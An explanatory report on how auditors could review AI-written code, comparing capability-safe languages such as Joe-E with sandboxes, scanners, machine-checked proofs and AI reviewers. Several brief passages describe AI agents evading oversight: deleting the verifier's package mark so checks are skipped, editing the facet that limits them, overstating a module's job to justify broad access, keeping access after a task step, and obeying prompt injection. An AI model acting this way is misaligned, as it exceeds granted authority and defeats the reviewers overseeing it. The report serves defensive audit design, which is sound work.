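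This is a fair description of E, but it understates what Joe-E can do. The Joe-E verifier checks code before it runs, and a method can require an `Immutable` argument, as the image viewer did with its decoders. An immutable object cannot hold a file or a network connection, so a Joe-E programmer could probably write a wrapper whose `map` method accepts only such objects. However, Joe-E has nothing like a capture set. Its general-purpose types can exclude every capability or allow any, but they cannot allow only the log.

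Odersky and colleagues also discuss Haskell, whose types already separate pure functions from those with side effects. Haskell has no built-in object capabilities, so programmers would have to imitate them with more complicated types. Odersky and colleagues are wary of inventing a new language because people must be able to read and edit what agents write, and because models learn from examples written by people. Readability would matter even more in an audit, because the auditor's job is to read the code.

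### Languages that models have rarely seen

Scala is a fairly well-known language, and its safe mode mostly removes features. E has its own syntax, and few people have written programs in it. Several studies from 2026 tested how well models write code in languages that are rare in their training data.

The least encouraging results come from models working alone. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models on 227 hard programming tasks translated into nine languages. The models solved 59 to 89% of the tasks in Python and Java, which each have more than 18 million public projects on GitHub. In languages such as Racket and Haskell, they solved 27 to 84%. In Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages with 2,900 and 400 projects, they solved at most 1%. Further training on the little code available, combined with a method that preserves the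 model's ability to follow instructions, raised this above 25%. But the models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose training data ended in 2023, before either language had a stable version.

*Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on Cangjie, a language Huawei released in 2024. Most models performed very poorly without help. More than four-fifths of the failed programs contained syntax from other languages, which the compiler rejected. A summary of Cangjie's syntax, about 2,100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), gave the most improvement relative to the number of tokens used. Agents that could read the documentation, run the compiler and correct their mistakes scored highest, but they used 10 to 120 times as many tokens as a single request. Giving a model a working Python version of the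 program sometimes made the results worse, because the model copied Python conventions into Cangjie.

Agents can do much better than models working alone, even in languages designed to be awkward, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) reported that leading models solved 0 to 11% of 80 simple problems in such languages, but all of them in Python or JavaScript. Three months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), agents could edit files and run their programs before submitting them. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting averaged 99.7% across four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. The weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, averaged 11.3%, although it did nearly as well as the others on a standard test of repairing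 Python projects. A team choosing a model for an unusual language should therefore test it in that language.

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this in Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29 and Opus from 64 to 27. In one case, Opus failed with a directly written program of 1,884 bytes and then succeeded with a generated one of 24,500 bytes. A verifier can check generated code as easily as any other, but a person reading it for wrong results would have a much harder time. Models have less reason to generate code this way in E or Joe-E, which have ordinary functions and variable names.

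Written advice to use the same strategy did not help the weaker agents much. But with a small library of working helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12. A short written guide was enough to help with Cangjie, probably because Cangjie resembles languages the models can already write and they mainly needed its syntax.

### What this means for E, Joe-E or a new language

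Nobody appears to have published a test of AI models on E or Joe-E. Joe-E should be easier for them, since every Joe-E program is also a Java program and models have been trained on a lot of Java. They would probably still use forbidden features that are common in ordinary Java, such as `finally`, a static cache or a file opened by name. The verifier would reject these, and the agent could correct them, as agents used Scala's error messages to fix their code. The age of Joe-E's tools is a more serious obstacle. Someone would have to update the verifier for today's Java and tame many more library classes, or agents would keep trying to use methods that aren't on the allowed list.

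E is closer to Cangjie or Gleam. A model without help would probably mix in syntax from other languages, but a strong agent with the manual and a working copy of E could probably learn it during the task. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent built for this, which searches a language's documentation and runs small programs to check its understanding. But many mistakes in E show up only when the faulty line runs, so an agent would need good tests to find them. Reviewers would also have to learn E.

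A new language would start with no public code, but its designers could help AI models write it by providing a short guide to the syntax, a library of working examples and clear error messages. Strong agents could probably write it well enough. They would use extra tokens, which cost money, though further training might reduce the number.

None of these studies measured how well models divide a program's authority among its parts. A benchmark counts a program as correct if it passes the tests, even if every object in it can reach every file. Odersky and colleagues reproduce one program that suggests models may need to be told to limit the access they request. The agent's task was to look at some Scala files in a folder called `sample-data`, but its code requested access to the whole project. The compiler rejected the program because of a mistake in a type, not because the request was too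 broad.

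## Would sandboxes, scanners or proofs serve a reviewer better?

To get the guarantees of a capability-safe language, a team has to write new code in it or convert existing code, and somebody has to maintain the language's tools. Other ways of checking AI-written code require less of this work. A team can run an ordinary Python or Go program in a sandbox, scan it for calls to powerful library functions, or have a second AI model review it. AI models can also write mathematical proofs about code. These methods differ in what a reviewer must still read, what the reviewer has to trust, and which faults they miss.

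### A boundary around the whole program

A sandbox restricts a running program from outside. An operating system can block a process from everything except certain folders. A container gives a group of processes their own view of the files and network, though they still share the machine's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs a separate operating system.

Suppose a company runs its billing program in a sandbox, a container that holds only the billing files and can connect only to the company's mail server. A reviewer can read the container's settings, perhaps twenty lines, and conclude that no code in the program can contact any other server. This is true whatever language or libraries the program uses, and even if it generates new code as it runs. The sandbox can also cap the program's memory and processor time, which Joe-E cannot do.

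A sandbox's settings apply to the whole program. If the invoice module and the payroll module run in the same process, they have the same rights. The invoice module can overwrite the payroll file because the payroll module needs to, and it can email customers' records because some other module sends mail. The reviewer has to read the code to find out whether it does either. The company could split the program into processes and put a sandbox around each. This works for a few large parts but not for thousands of objects, because every process uses memory and the parts have to exchange messages instead of calling one another.

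The sandbox, as the outer boundary, is probably still harder to break than Joe-E. Joe-E's security depends on a correct judgment about every library method it allows, whereas a virtual machine only needs to secure the few emulated devices that the program inside can use. Many companies also rely on the same few sandboxes, so flaws in them get a lot of attention.

Sandboxes still have some flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws found by its Claude models includes one in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. The flaw allowed out-of-bounds writes in the host computer's memory. Another, in the container tool runc, let a container image cause writes to the host's files. The dashboard also lists an escape from the sandbox of Twig, a language for web page templates, through a form of assignment that its checks missed. That escape resembles Caja's problems with JavaScript syntax.

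### WebAssembly components

WebAssembly lies between a sandbox and a capability-safe language. It is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and many other languages. A program called the host runs the WebAssembly code, and the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) defines how the host can give that code access to files and networks. WASI's *Security* explains that the code starts with no outside access and gets only what the host grants.

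WASI represents a resource with a handle, which fits the definition of a capability. According to a copy of the project's README on ecosyste.ms, a running component can get a handle only when another component passes it one. A few functions require no handle, but the host can replace them with its own versions, much as the caller of E's loader decides what each name in a module refers to.

These rules are close to E's, but they apply between components instead of between objects. Inside a component, handles are small numbers that index a table, like Unix file descriptors, so any function there can use any handle the component holds. If an AI system compiles the whole billing program into one component, the reviewer learns no more about the invoice module than they would from a container. If the invoice module is a separate component and receives only a handle for its output file, the reviewer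 can skip its code when checking what can access the payroll file.

Someone has to define an interface for every component, and passing data between components takes extra work, so wrapping each purse in a game in its own component would be impractical. Components are better suited to larger parts written by different agents or companies. A capability-safe language could divide authority more finely inside each component. In both cases, the reviewer also has to trust the host's functions, which need as much care as a tamed library.

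### Scanners that list a program's powers

A scanner works on existing code without changing it. Google's Capslock, a scanner for Go programs, builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. It follows the graph from each package to the standard library functions that open files, use the network or start other programs. If a package for formatting dates can reach a network function, even indirectly, Capslock reports it. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* calls these powers capabilities, though they are ambient authority, not references passed to the package.

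Changes in the list may be more useful than the list itself. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of package updates introduce a new power, so warnings about new powers would be rare enough for people to take seriously. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026), a tool built on Capslock, saves the current list alongside the code and fails the build when the list changes. Unlike LavaMoat, neither Capslock nor *capcheck* blocks anything while the program runs.

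Cargo Scan, a tool for Rust, also records the reviewer's decisions. As Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively*, explain, it flags each place where a package uses Rust's `unsafe` features, which can bypass memory safety, or calls a part of the standard library that reaches the operating system. The reviewer marks each place as safe, unsafe or dependent on the caller. A function like this one depends on the caller:

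```
fn read_settings(path: &Path) -> String {
    fs::read_to_string(path).unwrap()
}
```

The function has the same problem as `cp`. It is harmless if `path` names a settings file and dangerous if it names a private key. Once the reviewer marks it, Cargo Scan flags every function that calls it, including those in other packages.

Zoghbi and colleagues used Cargo Scan to audit hyper, a popular library for web communication, and the packages it depends on, 30 packages with about 160,000 lines in total. In the median package, 0.2% of the lines were left to inspect. Safety depended on the caller for 30.8% of functions, and for 5.2% the relevant caller could be in another package. In a survey of the 10,000 most used Rust packages, 3,434 had no dangerous effects, and about 3% of packages contained 85% of the effects. The team also tried the tool on a commercial product for more than a year and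 found that reviews of new packages took a few hours instead of several days.

Nobody has published comparable measurements for Joe-E. But the tool's designers did the reviewing themselves, and in half of the packages they had to inspect more than 0.2% of the lines. That figure covers only the search for dangerous operations, so a reviewer checking that hyper handles web traffic correctly would have to read far more.

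The main weakness of a scanner's report is that it doesn't show how far each power extends. Capslock can report that the invoice module opens files but not that it opens only `out.txt`. If the module already uses the network for a good reason, adding code that uploads invoices elsewhere may not change the list of powers in the report. If the module can start other programs, the rest of the list is almost meaningless, because those programs can do anything the user can. McClintock and Dethridge found that 9% of Go packages depend on another package that uses Go's library for starting programs.

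Scanners can also fail to determine what code does. Capslock's sample report for an ordinary project lists reflection, unsafe pointers and code that the tool could not analyze. Joe-E forbids the first two, but a scanner can only warn about them. Capslock may also miss functions that a program includes only when built for a different operating system.

A scanner needs a list of dangerous library functions, and any dangerous function missing from the list looks harmless. ADsafe's list of forbidden names had the same weakness. Cargo Scan reduces the risk by listing whole sections of the library, but it can fail silently in another way. In a test of several tools, *Crustify* (2026) found that Cargo Scan reports no effects, and signals success, when a package's settings file does not state the package's version number literally. An automatic check would then accept the package without anyone having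 examined it.

Even a perfect list of effects would not reveal poor code. *Cargo Sherlock* (2025) describes a tool that rates Rust packages partly by their effects and partly by how trusted their authors are. The tool examined `serde_yml`, an AI-maintained copy of a well-regarded library. The copy introduced no new side effects, so an effect scan alone would not have flagged it.

Scanners are the best of these tools for code that a team cannot rewrite, including the ordinary Java or Rust that a capability-safe program relies on. Their results also improve when programmers adopt the capability style. McClintock and Dethridge advise package authors to accept an object that represents a set of files instead of opening files themselves. The scanner then reports the file access in the code that supplies the object, where a reviewer would expect to find it.

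### Proofs that code is correct

Sandboxes and scanners would both let through the invoice module's wrong tax formula. A machine-checked proof could catch it. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, such as this one in the language Dafny:

```
method tax(amount: int, percent: int) returns (t: int)
    requires amount >= 0 && percent >= 0
    ensures t == amount * percent / 100
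```

The `requires` line limits the inputs, and the `ensures` line specifies what must be true of the result. Dafny rejects the method if its body divides by 10 instead of 100. A proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a test checks a few.

Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. AI models can now write a proof, read the checker's error messages and try again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. A model's mistakes in a proof do little harm, because the proof checker, a fairly small program, rejects any invalid proof.

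In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models formal specifications and asked for both the code and a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a proof tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. Most tasks involved a single function. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 projects with several modules each, all in Lean. The strongest agent completed 27, and ten were not completed by any agent tested. *Vero* left out most programs whose parts run at the same time, which are among the hardest to get right.

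The largest effort so far proved something narrower about existing programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers made specifications from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that the program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

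People need to know what those 180 million lines establish, even though nobody has to read them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 entry points in the libraries and a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. A program that finished normally with a wrong answer could still satisfy them, unless an assertion in the test caught the mistake.

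The reviewer therefore has to review the specification. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes how a reviewer could read a 25-line specification and leave the implementation to the proof checker. This saves a lot of work when the specification is much simpler than the code. The specification for `tax` isn't much simpler, because it repeats the formula. If the law requires rounding up and the programmer gets this wrong in both the specification and the code, the proof will still succeed.

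A short specification can also leave out something important. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. That property is essential, but a program that never compressed anything would have it too. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own benchmark that trivial programs could satisfy. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on agents that wrote a large collection of proved security software. It says the largest remaining risk is a specification that does not match the official standard. Ordinary tests and human review of the specifications caught errors that the proofs had not.

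A proof can also be about a model of the program rather than the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how Claude rewrote part of a product in Lean and found enough bugs to produce 16 pull requests. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not establish that the original code is correct, since the model may differ from it. The proof checker is also part of the trusted computing base. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean had a soundness bug, the kind of error that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. It recommends extra tests before relying on Lean code written by AI.

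A proof gives a reviewer more assurance than a limit on authority does when the code is small and has a clear purpose, like the `Purse` class or a file decoder. A proof is less helpful for code that lays out an invoice, because nobody can state in a few lines what a good invoice looks like. A limit on authority needs no such statement, because it holds whatever the module is meant to do.

Proofs and capability safety work well together. A proof about one module usually needs assumptions about the code around it, and capability safety can justify some of them. For example, Drossopoulou and colleagues' proof about the shop relied on an unknown buyer being unable to obtain the account's key. Proofs would also be a good way to check verifiers and tamed libraries.

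### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can look for every kind of fault, including wrong results, without a specification or a special language. It also does not tire after 100 lines as a person does. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the security flaws in CyberGym, a standard test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

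Checking and fixing what they find takes longer. Anthropic's dashboard gives these figures for open-source software as of November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

The firms reviewed only about a sixth of the total and confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. Many reports went to maintainers without such a review. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws, though this share should rise because patches take time.

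VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account. It counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than two months earlier, while the number of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the lower count to a narrower definition. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even by the larger count, far more flaws have been found than fixed.

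These figures come from old projects whose maintainers are often volunteers. A company reviewing its own new code could have an agent fix a flaw immediately, so its backlog of fixes should be shorter. It would still need to check which reports were correct. KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning service that checks each finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports.

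Logic bugs are harder to confirm than crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs break a program's implicit rules and rarely cause a failure that automatic tools can detect. It compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. The invoice module's tax formula has such a bug. The program runs without errors, and a reviewer has to know the tax rules to see that the result is wrong.

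Someone can reproduce a flaw that an AI reviewer reports, but if the reviewer reports no flaws, that is only weak evidence that the code is sound, because the reviewer may have missed something. By contrast, when Joe-E's verifier accepts a class, it rules out certain faults, provided the verifier and the taming list are correct.

### Does limited authority help an AI reviewer?

Limiting the code's authority should help an AI reviewer as it helps a person, by leaving less code to check. No published experiment appears to have compared AI reviewers' performance on capability-safe and ordinary versions of the same program, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

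The largest benefit may be in sorting the reports. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. In a capability-safe program, a module's authority limits the damage its flaws can do. A flaw in the image viewer's decoder, for example, couldn't expose the customer database, so reviewers could postpone a report about it and start with modules that handle money or private data.

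Capability-safe languages would also prevent many of these flaws, because they have to be memory-safe. Roughly two-thirds of the individual flaws with public CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard involve reading or writing the wrong memory, or using memory after the program has released it. Much of the affected software is written in C, so the share would be smaller for new code in Python or Java. The rest include faulty login checks and database queries that attackers can alter. Limiting the code's authority would reduce the damage from some of these remaining flaws but would not remove them.

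AI reviewers could also examine the code that capability safety depends on. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes agents that audited 19 Rust packages, most of them wrappers that are supposed to make C libraries or the operating system safe to use. Programs rely on these wrappers to be safe, as they do on the wrappers in a tamed library. The agents found confirmed flaws in packages with millions of downloads. A similar search of Joe-E's taming list would cover a limited amount of code, and each correction would benefit every program written in Joe-E.

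### How the approaches compare

A sandbox and a scanner are the obvious first steps for existing software, since neither requires rewriting the code. For new AI-written software, a capability-safe language offers finer limits than either and, unlike proofs, doesn't require a specification for every module. It still needs a sandbox in case the language fails, and proofs or careful review where a wrong result would do serious harm.

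| Approach | What a reviewer still reads | What the reviewer trusts | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-safe language | Code that hands out capabilities, and modules whose results matter | Compiler, runtime, verifier and tamed library | Wrong results, misuse of granted access, endless loops, covert channels |
| Operating-system or virtual-machine sandbox | The settings, plus all the code for questions about parts inside | Operating system or virtual-machine software | Any harm within the whole program's permissions |
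| WebAssembly components | What the host and other components pass to each one | WebAssembly runtime and the host's functions | Any harm within one component's permissions |
| Scanner | Flagged code and its callers | The scanner and its list of dangerous functions | Wrong results, misuse of expected powers, calls it cannot trace |
| Machine-checked proof | The specification | Proof checker and its model of the program or machine | Anything the specification omits or gets wrong |
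| AI reviewer | Its reports, and code where a missed fault would be costly | The reviewing model | Any fault the model misses |

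## How would an audit run if AI-written code had to be capability-safe?

Suppose a company requires its AI agents to write a billing program in a capability-safe language, and an auditor has to decide whether to approve it. The advice that Joe-E's designers give to reviewers suggests that the auditor should start with the code that hands out capabilities, then read the modules that hold powerful ones, and leave much of the rest to the compiler.

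### The order of work

The program's starting point might look like this, in simplified form:

```
main(system):
    customers = system.database("customers")
    mail = system.connect("mail.example.com")
    folder = system.folder("/billing/invoices")

    importer = new Importer(customers)
    invoicer = new Invoicer(customers.readOnly(), folder)
    sender = new Sender(mail, folder.readOnly())
```

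The auditor approves or rejects each grant. `Importer` only has to add new customers, but it receives the whole database and could delete every record. The auditor rejects this grant and asks for a facet that can only add records. `Sender` needs both of its capabilities, so the auditor approves them. But `Sender` could email an invoice to the wrong person, so the auditor also marks the module for reading. `Invoicer` has no mail connection, but it writes to the folder that `Sender` reads. It could hide one customer's details in another customer's invoice, so the auditor marks it too.

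These decisions require a description of what each module is for, which the person who ordered the program should supply. If the agent writes the description, the agent can justify an excessive grant by describing a larger job for the module.

Next, the auditor reads the marked modules and any code that weakens a capability, such as the two `readOnly` methods. Mettler and colleagues traced references in this way during a security review of the Waterken server, to check which capabilities it gives applications. They report that in well-designed systems the method lets reviewers focus on a small fraction of the code at a time.

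The compiler and verifier check the remaining modules, and the auditor has to confirm that these checks took place. Joe-E's verifier examines only packages marked `@IsJoeE`. If an agent deletes the mark, the verifier skips the package, which becomes ordinary Java with all of Java's powers. The auditor therefore needs a list of unmarked packages and should run the verifier on a machine whose settings the agent can't change.

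When an agent later changes the program, the auditor first checks what authority the change adds. In an example from AILANG's designers, who made the language for AI systems, one agent tidies up some code and adds a cache that writes to a file. A second agent compares the effects of the old and new versions and rejects the change. The first agent must then declare the new effect or remove the cache.

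The comparison would have to cover both the grants in `main` and the methods on objects that modules already hold, because a new method on one of those objects can also widen a module's authority.

### An estimate of the reading

This example uses assumed numbers, including the reading speed, to show how much time an auditor might save. A program has 400 modules of 250 lines each, and 40 of them hold outside authority, such as access to files, a database or the network. The auditor reads 200 lines an hour.

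| Modules the auditor reads | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All 400, as in an ordinary language | 100,000 | 500 |
| 160 that hold outside authority | 40,000 | 200 |
| 40 that hold outside authority | 10,000 | 50 |

With 40 such modules, the auditor saves 90% of the reading. With 160, the saving falls to 60%, which could happen if the agents gave a database connection to every module that might someday need one.

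In the Waterken server, a real program, about 24% of the code is ordinary Java outside Joe-E's guarantees, which is between the 10% and 40% in the example. Some of the server's Joe-E code also holds powerful capabilities and needs reading, so the share to read was higher than 24%. However, a server probably does more low-level work than a billing program.

Reading speed matters just as much if the author may be hostile. The experts who searched Pvote for planted bugs covered about five lines an hour. At that rate, the 40 modules would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

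Agents also keep changing the program. If they rewrite 40 modules a week, reading all of them takes 50 hours. If one in ten holds outside authority, the auditor can start with those four modules and read them in 5 hours. With the less careful design, the auditor would have to start with 16 modules, which would take 20 hours.

These figures don't cover correctness, because the verifier would accept a wrong result from any of the 360 modules that the auditor skips. Somebody still has to test those modules, prove properties of them or read them. An auditor who reads every module for correctness would again need 500 hours. The estimate also leaves out `main`, the compiler and the tamed library, although many programs can share the work of checking the last two.

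### Who designs the boundaries?

Whoever divides the program into modules decides whether 40 or 160 of them hold outside authority. Mettler and colleagues suggest that an expert make that decision and that less specialized programmers only fill in the modules.

AI models are well suited to filling in the modules. They can already write code that passes such a checker, at least in languages close to ones they know, and the interface limits the damage from a bad module whoever wrote it. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same division within a single program. The program has a gap, called a hole, for an AI model to fill. The model's code can use only the capabilities available at that point, even if the model receives a prompt injection with instructions to do more.

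Some programmers already work in a similar way. *Type signatures as the human-AI contract* reports one Scala developer's experience after a year of building production systems, with AI agents writing over 90% of the implementation code and people reviewing the signatures. Its example signature uses the type `IO`, which shows only that a function may have side effects. An auditor would also need the signature to show which files or servers the function can reach.

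An AI system could also design the boundaries, but the program's owner would still have to decide whether to accept them, because a boundary records what the owner permits. Google's *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering* argues that people should design them because AI has a limited view of the context in which its code will run. That is a weaker reason, since it may matter less as models get better at handling large projects.

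If the AI system drafts the module boundaries, the auditor has to judge the design as well as check the grants. A module with too many capabilities is fairly easy to spot, but a design that needs more capabilities than an alternative would is harder to recognize. The auditor could ask another model for an alternative design and compare how many modules in each design hold outside authority.

AI-written trusted modules are a bigger problem, because the verifier might not catch a mistake in `main`, a facet or a wrapper written in an unrestricted language. People would have to read this code line by line, or read the specification for a machine-checked proof of it. It would also help to keep trusted code in separate packages that agents can't change without approval. Otherwise, an agent fixing an invoice could edit the facet that limits it.

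### Recent proposals for AI-written code

Before coding agents were common, *AI-generated code needs permission labels* (Henley, 2023) proposed a simpler form of this idea, in which every piece of generated code is labeled with the permissions it needs, as phone apps are. Henley had been testing a prototype that used GPT-3, and the generated code had deleted files from the hard drive and restarted the computer. Henley had good results asking ChatGPT to produce the labels, but a model can label code wrongly. Several people have since proposed languages in which a compiler enforces the permissions.

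Lavi (2026), in *Architecture as Program*, wants people to review a graph instead of code. Each node of the graph is a component, and each connection shows data moving between components. A `with` clause lists the outside resources a node can use, so an invoice component might look like this:

```
node WriteInvoice : (Order) → Invoice
    with DBHandle<'invoices', append>
```

A person describes a change in ordinary language, and an AI tool turns the description into a proposed change to the graph. After people approve the new graph, agents write the code for each node, automatic checks compare it with the node's declarations, and the change is merged. People would not routinely read the code inside the nodes.

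Lavi's nodes cannot pass capabilities to one another. A reviewer can therefore see in the graph all the authority each node has, but a running program cannot give a node access to something new, such as a file the user has just chosen. Agents also write each node without seeing the others' code. Lavi acknowledges that models usually do better with more context, so people would have to put shared conventions, such as when to retry a failed request, into the types and contracts.

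This is still a proposal, with no finished syntax or prototype. Lavi directed the work and Claude drafted most of the text. Each node would run in its own sandbox, and nobody has measured the overhead for a graph with hundreds of nodes. Lavi also lists making such a large graph readable as an unsolved problem, and a graph that reviewers can't follow wouldn't help them audit the code.

Onus, described by Randall, in *Introducing Onus*, has a working compiler, which is itself written in Onus. A function that produces a monthly report might begin like this:

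```
fn monthly_totals(db: sql.Db[ReadOnly], year: Int)
    -> Totals may sql.read, alloc
```

The function can read the database and use memory, but it can't write to the database, even by calling another function. If a model writes code that records each report in an audit table, the compiler rejects the code. The model can propose wider permissions, but it can't grant them to itself or weaken a function's contract to make faulty code pass.

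Onus also keeps a record of why each requirement is supposed to hold. The compiler may have proved it, the program may check it while running, or someone may have assumed it, for instance because a payment company promises never to charge a customer twice for one request. Randall wants reviewers to start with changes in this record and in the permissions. To look for missing requirements, Onus can remove a function's code and have a model rewrite it from the interface alone. If the new version meets every contract but is still unacceptable, the contracts are missing a requirement.

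As of September 2026, Randall had not yet built the tool people would use for reviewing. Randall calls the benefit a hypothesis and warns that the tool might make reviewers overconfident, leading them to stop reading implementations.

The Nexus language makes each function declare its permissions in a `require` clause. According to Nexus' *Design*, models handle code better when everything that affects a line is visible near it, and human review fails when access to files and networks is hidden. The compiler produces WebAssembly and has an option that lists the permissions a program needs. *WASM and WASI* lists seven permissions. The runtime enforces those for the console, files and the network, while only the compiler checks the other four, such as the clock and random numbers. `PermNet` covers the network in general, so an auditor can't tell from it which server a program contacts. Programmers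 can define narrower interfaces, such as one that only writes log messages.

Jo is the closest of these languages to E and Joe-E, and its creator names both as models. Liu (2026), in *I created a simple typed object-capability language Jo*, describes a compiler that lets only trusted code call functions written in other languages. Liu's introduction, *Jo*, gives the example of an AI-written function that summarizes a user's orders:

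```
def aiMain(): Unit receives ordersApi, IO.stdout
```

The function can query orders and print text. Trusted code implements `ordersApi` and can restrict it to the current user's orders, so an auditor would read that implementation instead of the AI's code. TypeScope's GitHub page hosts the language, some packages and a mathematical model of its capabilities. In June 2026, Liu said the language and its tools were still young and asked for feedback.

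All four accounts come from the people developing the ideas, and none appears to report a trial with reviewers. They are evidence that such tools can be built, but not that the tools make audits faster or more accurate.

### Existing code and trusted wrappers

A company with an existing Java program would have to convert it before turning on a verifier, because most of the code would otherwise fail. Some teams have already done part of the conversion through dependency injection, a common practice in which an object receives the resources it needs through its constructor instead of finding them itself. Programmers usually do this to make testing easier, but Mettler and colleagues point out that Joe-E requires the same restructuring.

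Lavi suggests starting with a wrapper around an entire existing service and a declaration of what the service uses. At first, this only makes the service's authority visible. Developers can then split the service into smaller components with less authority, and the stronger guarantees apply to the parts they have fully converted.

A partial conversion also saves less reading. Suppose 100 of the 400 modules in the earlier example remain ordinary Java, and 30 of the other 300 hold outside authority. The auditor would have to read 130 modules, which takes about 163 hours instead of 50. Agents could reduce the conversion work by rewriting old modules, but someone would have to check that the new versions still behave correctly.

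Even a completely new program needs libraries for tasks such as database access and encryption, and many of these are written in C or other unrestricted languages. According to the documentation of Milang, another small language with capabilities, C code can bypass the language's guarantees. The documentation describes two settings that forbid such code but says the compiler does not yet implement them. An auditor should therefore test that a restriction works before relying on it. Every new library also needs a wrapper, so if a company's agents often add libraries, its auditors will regularly have more trusted code to read.

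AI may make it easier for a new language to catch on. Ronacher, a software developer, expects people to adopt new languages that offer enough benefit, even if models have seen little code in them, and thinks familiar syntax would help. Giving up old habits was a large part of what made switching languages hard for human programmers. Agents don't have that difficulty, but the auditors still have to learn to read the new language.

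### Grants that grow and approvals without reading

Once a program is in use, its access grants tend to widen and outlast their purpose. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied coding agents that keep access after the step of a task they received it for. In a small controlled test, a monitor that withdrew access at the end of the step blocked all ten later attempts to use it, while an otherwise identical system allowed all ten. An auditor of software meant for continued use could likewise ask for an end date on a grant that serves a temporary job, such as importing old records.

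MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, already reviews changes in authority for part of its software. It uses LavaMoat, whose policy file includes a list of the other packages each package may use (OtterSec, 2024). If an update needs access that the policy doesn't allow, an automatic check fails, and MetaMask has a written process for reviewing the policy change. When the process began, the policy reviewers' approval was optional, but the company planned to make it mandatory soon. These rules limit what packages can access but don't require the whole program to be written in a capability-safe language.

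In April 2026, itsyoboieltr (2026), a contributor to the wallet, submitted a change to the bot that updates this file. The bot would copy the missing permissions directly from the failed check into the policy, which should take seconds instead of minutes. But a program then writes the wider grant automatically, and the main protection left is a person who reads it before approving.

People often don't read what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that over time users stopped paying close attention to these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that users approve 97% of them. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

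Hyrax's *claude code auto mode default august 14* reports that testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were judging single commands during a working session, so an auditor whose only job is to examine grants should do better. But the decline over a session suggests that an auditor who approves dozens of small grants a day will also start to miss bad ones.

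Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully. This is weaker evidence than the test, because people may reject a plan when they just want something else. Still, it would make sense to give auditors fewer and larger decisions. A company could collect all the new grants for a release into one list, with the reason for each, and have a classifier flag the suspicious ones first. It could also automatically approve grants that only reduce authority, as long as nobody has changed the facets they rely on.
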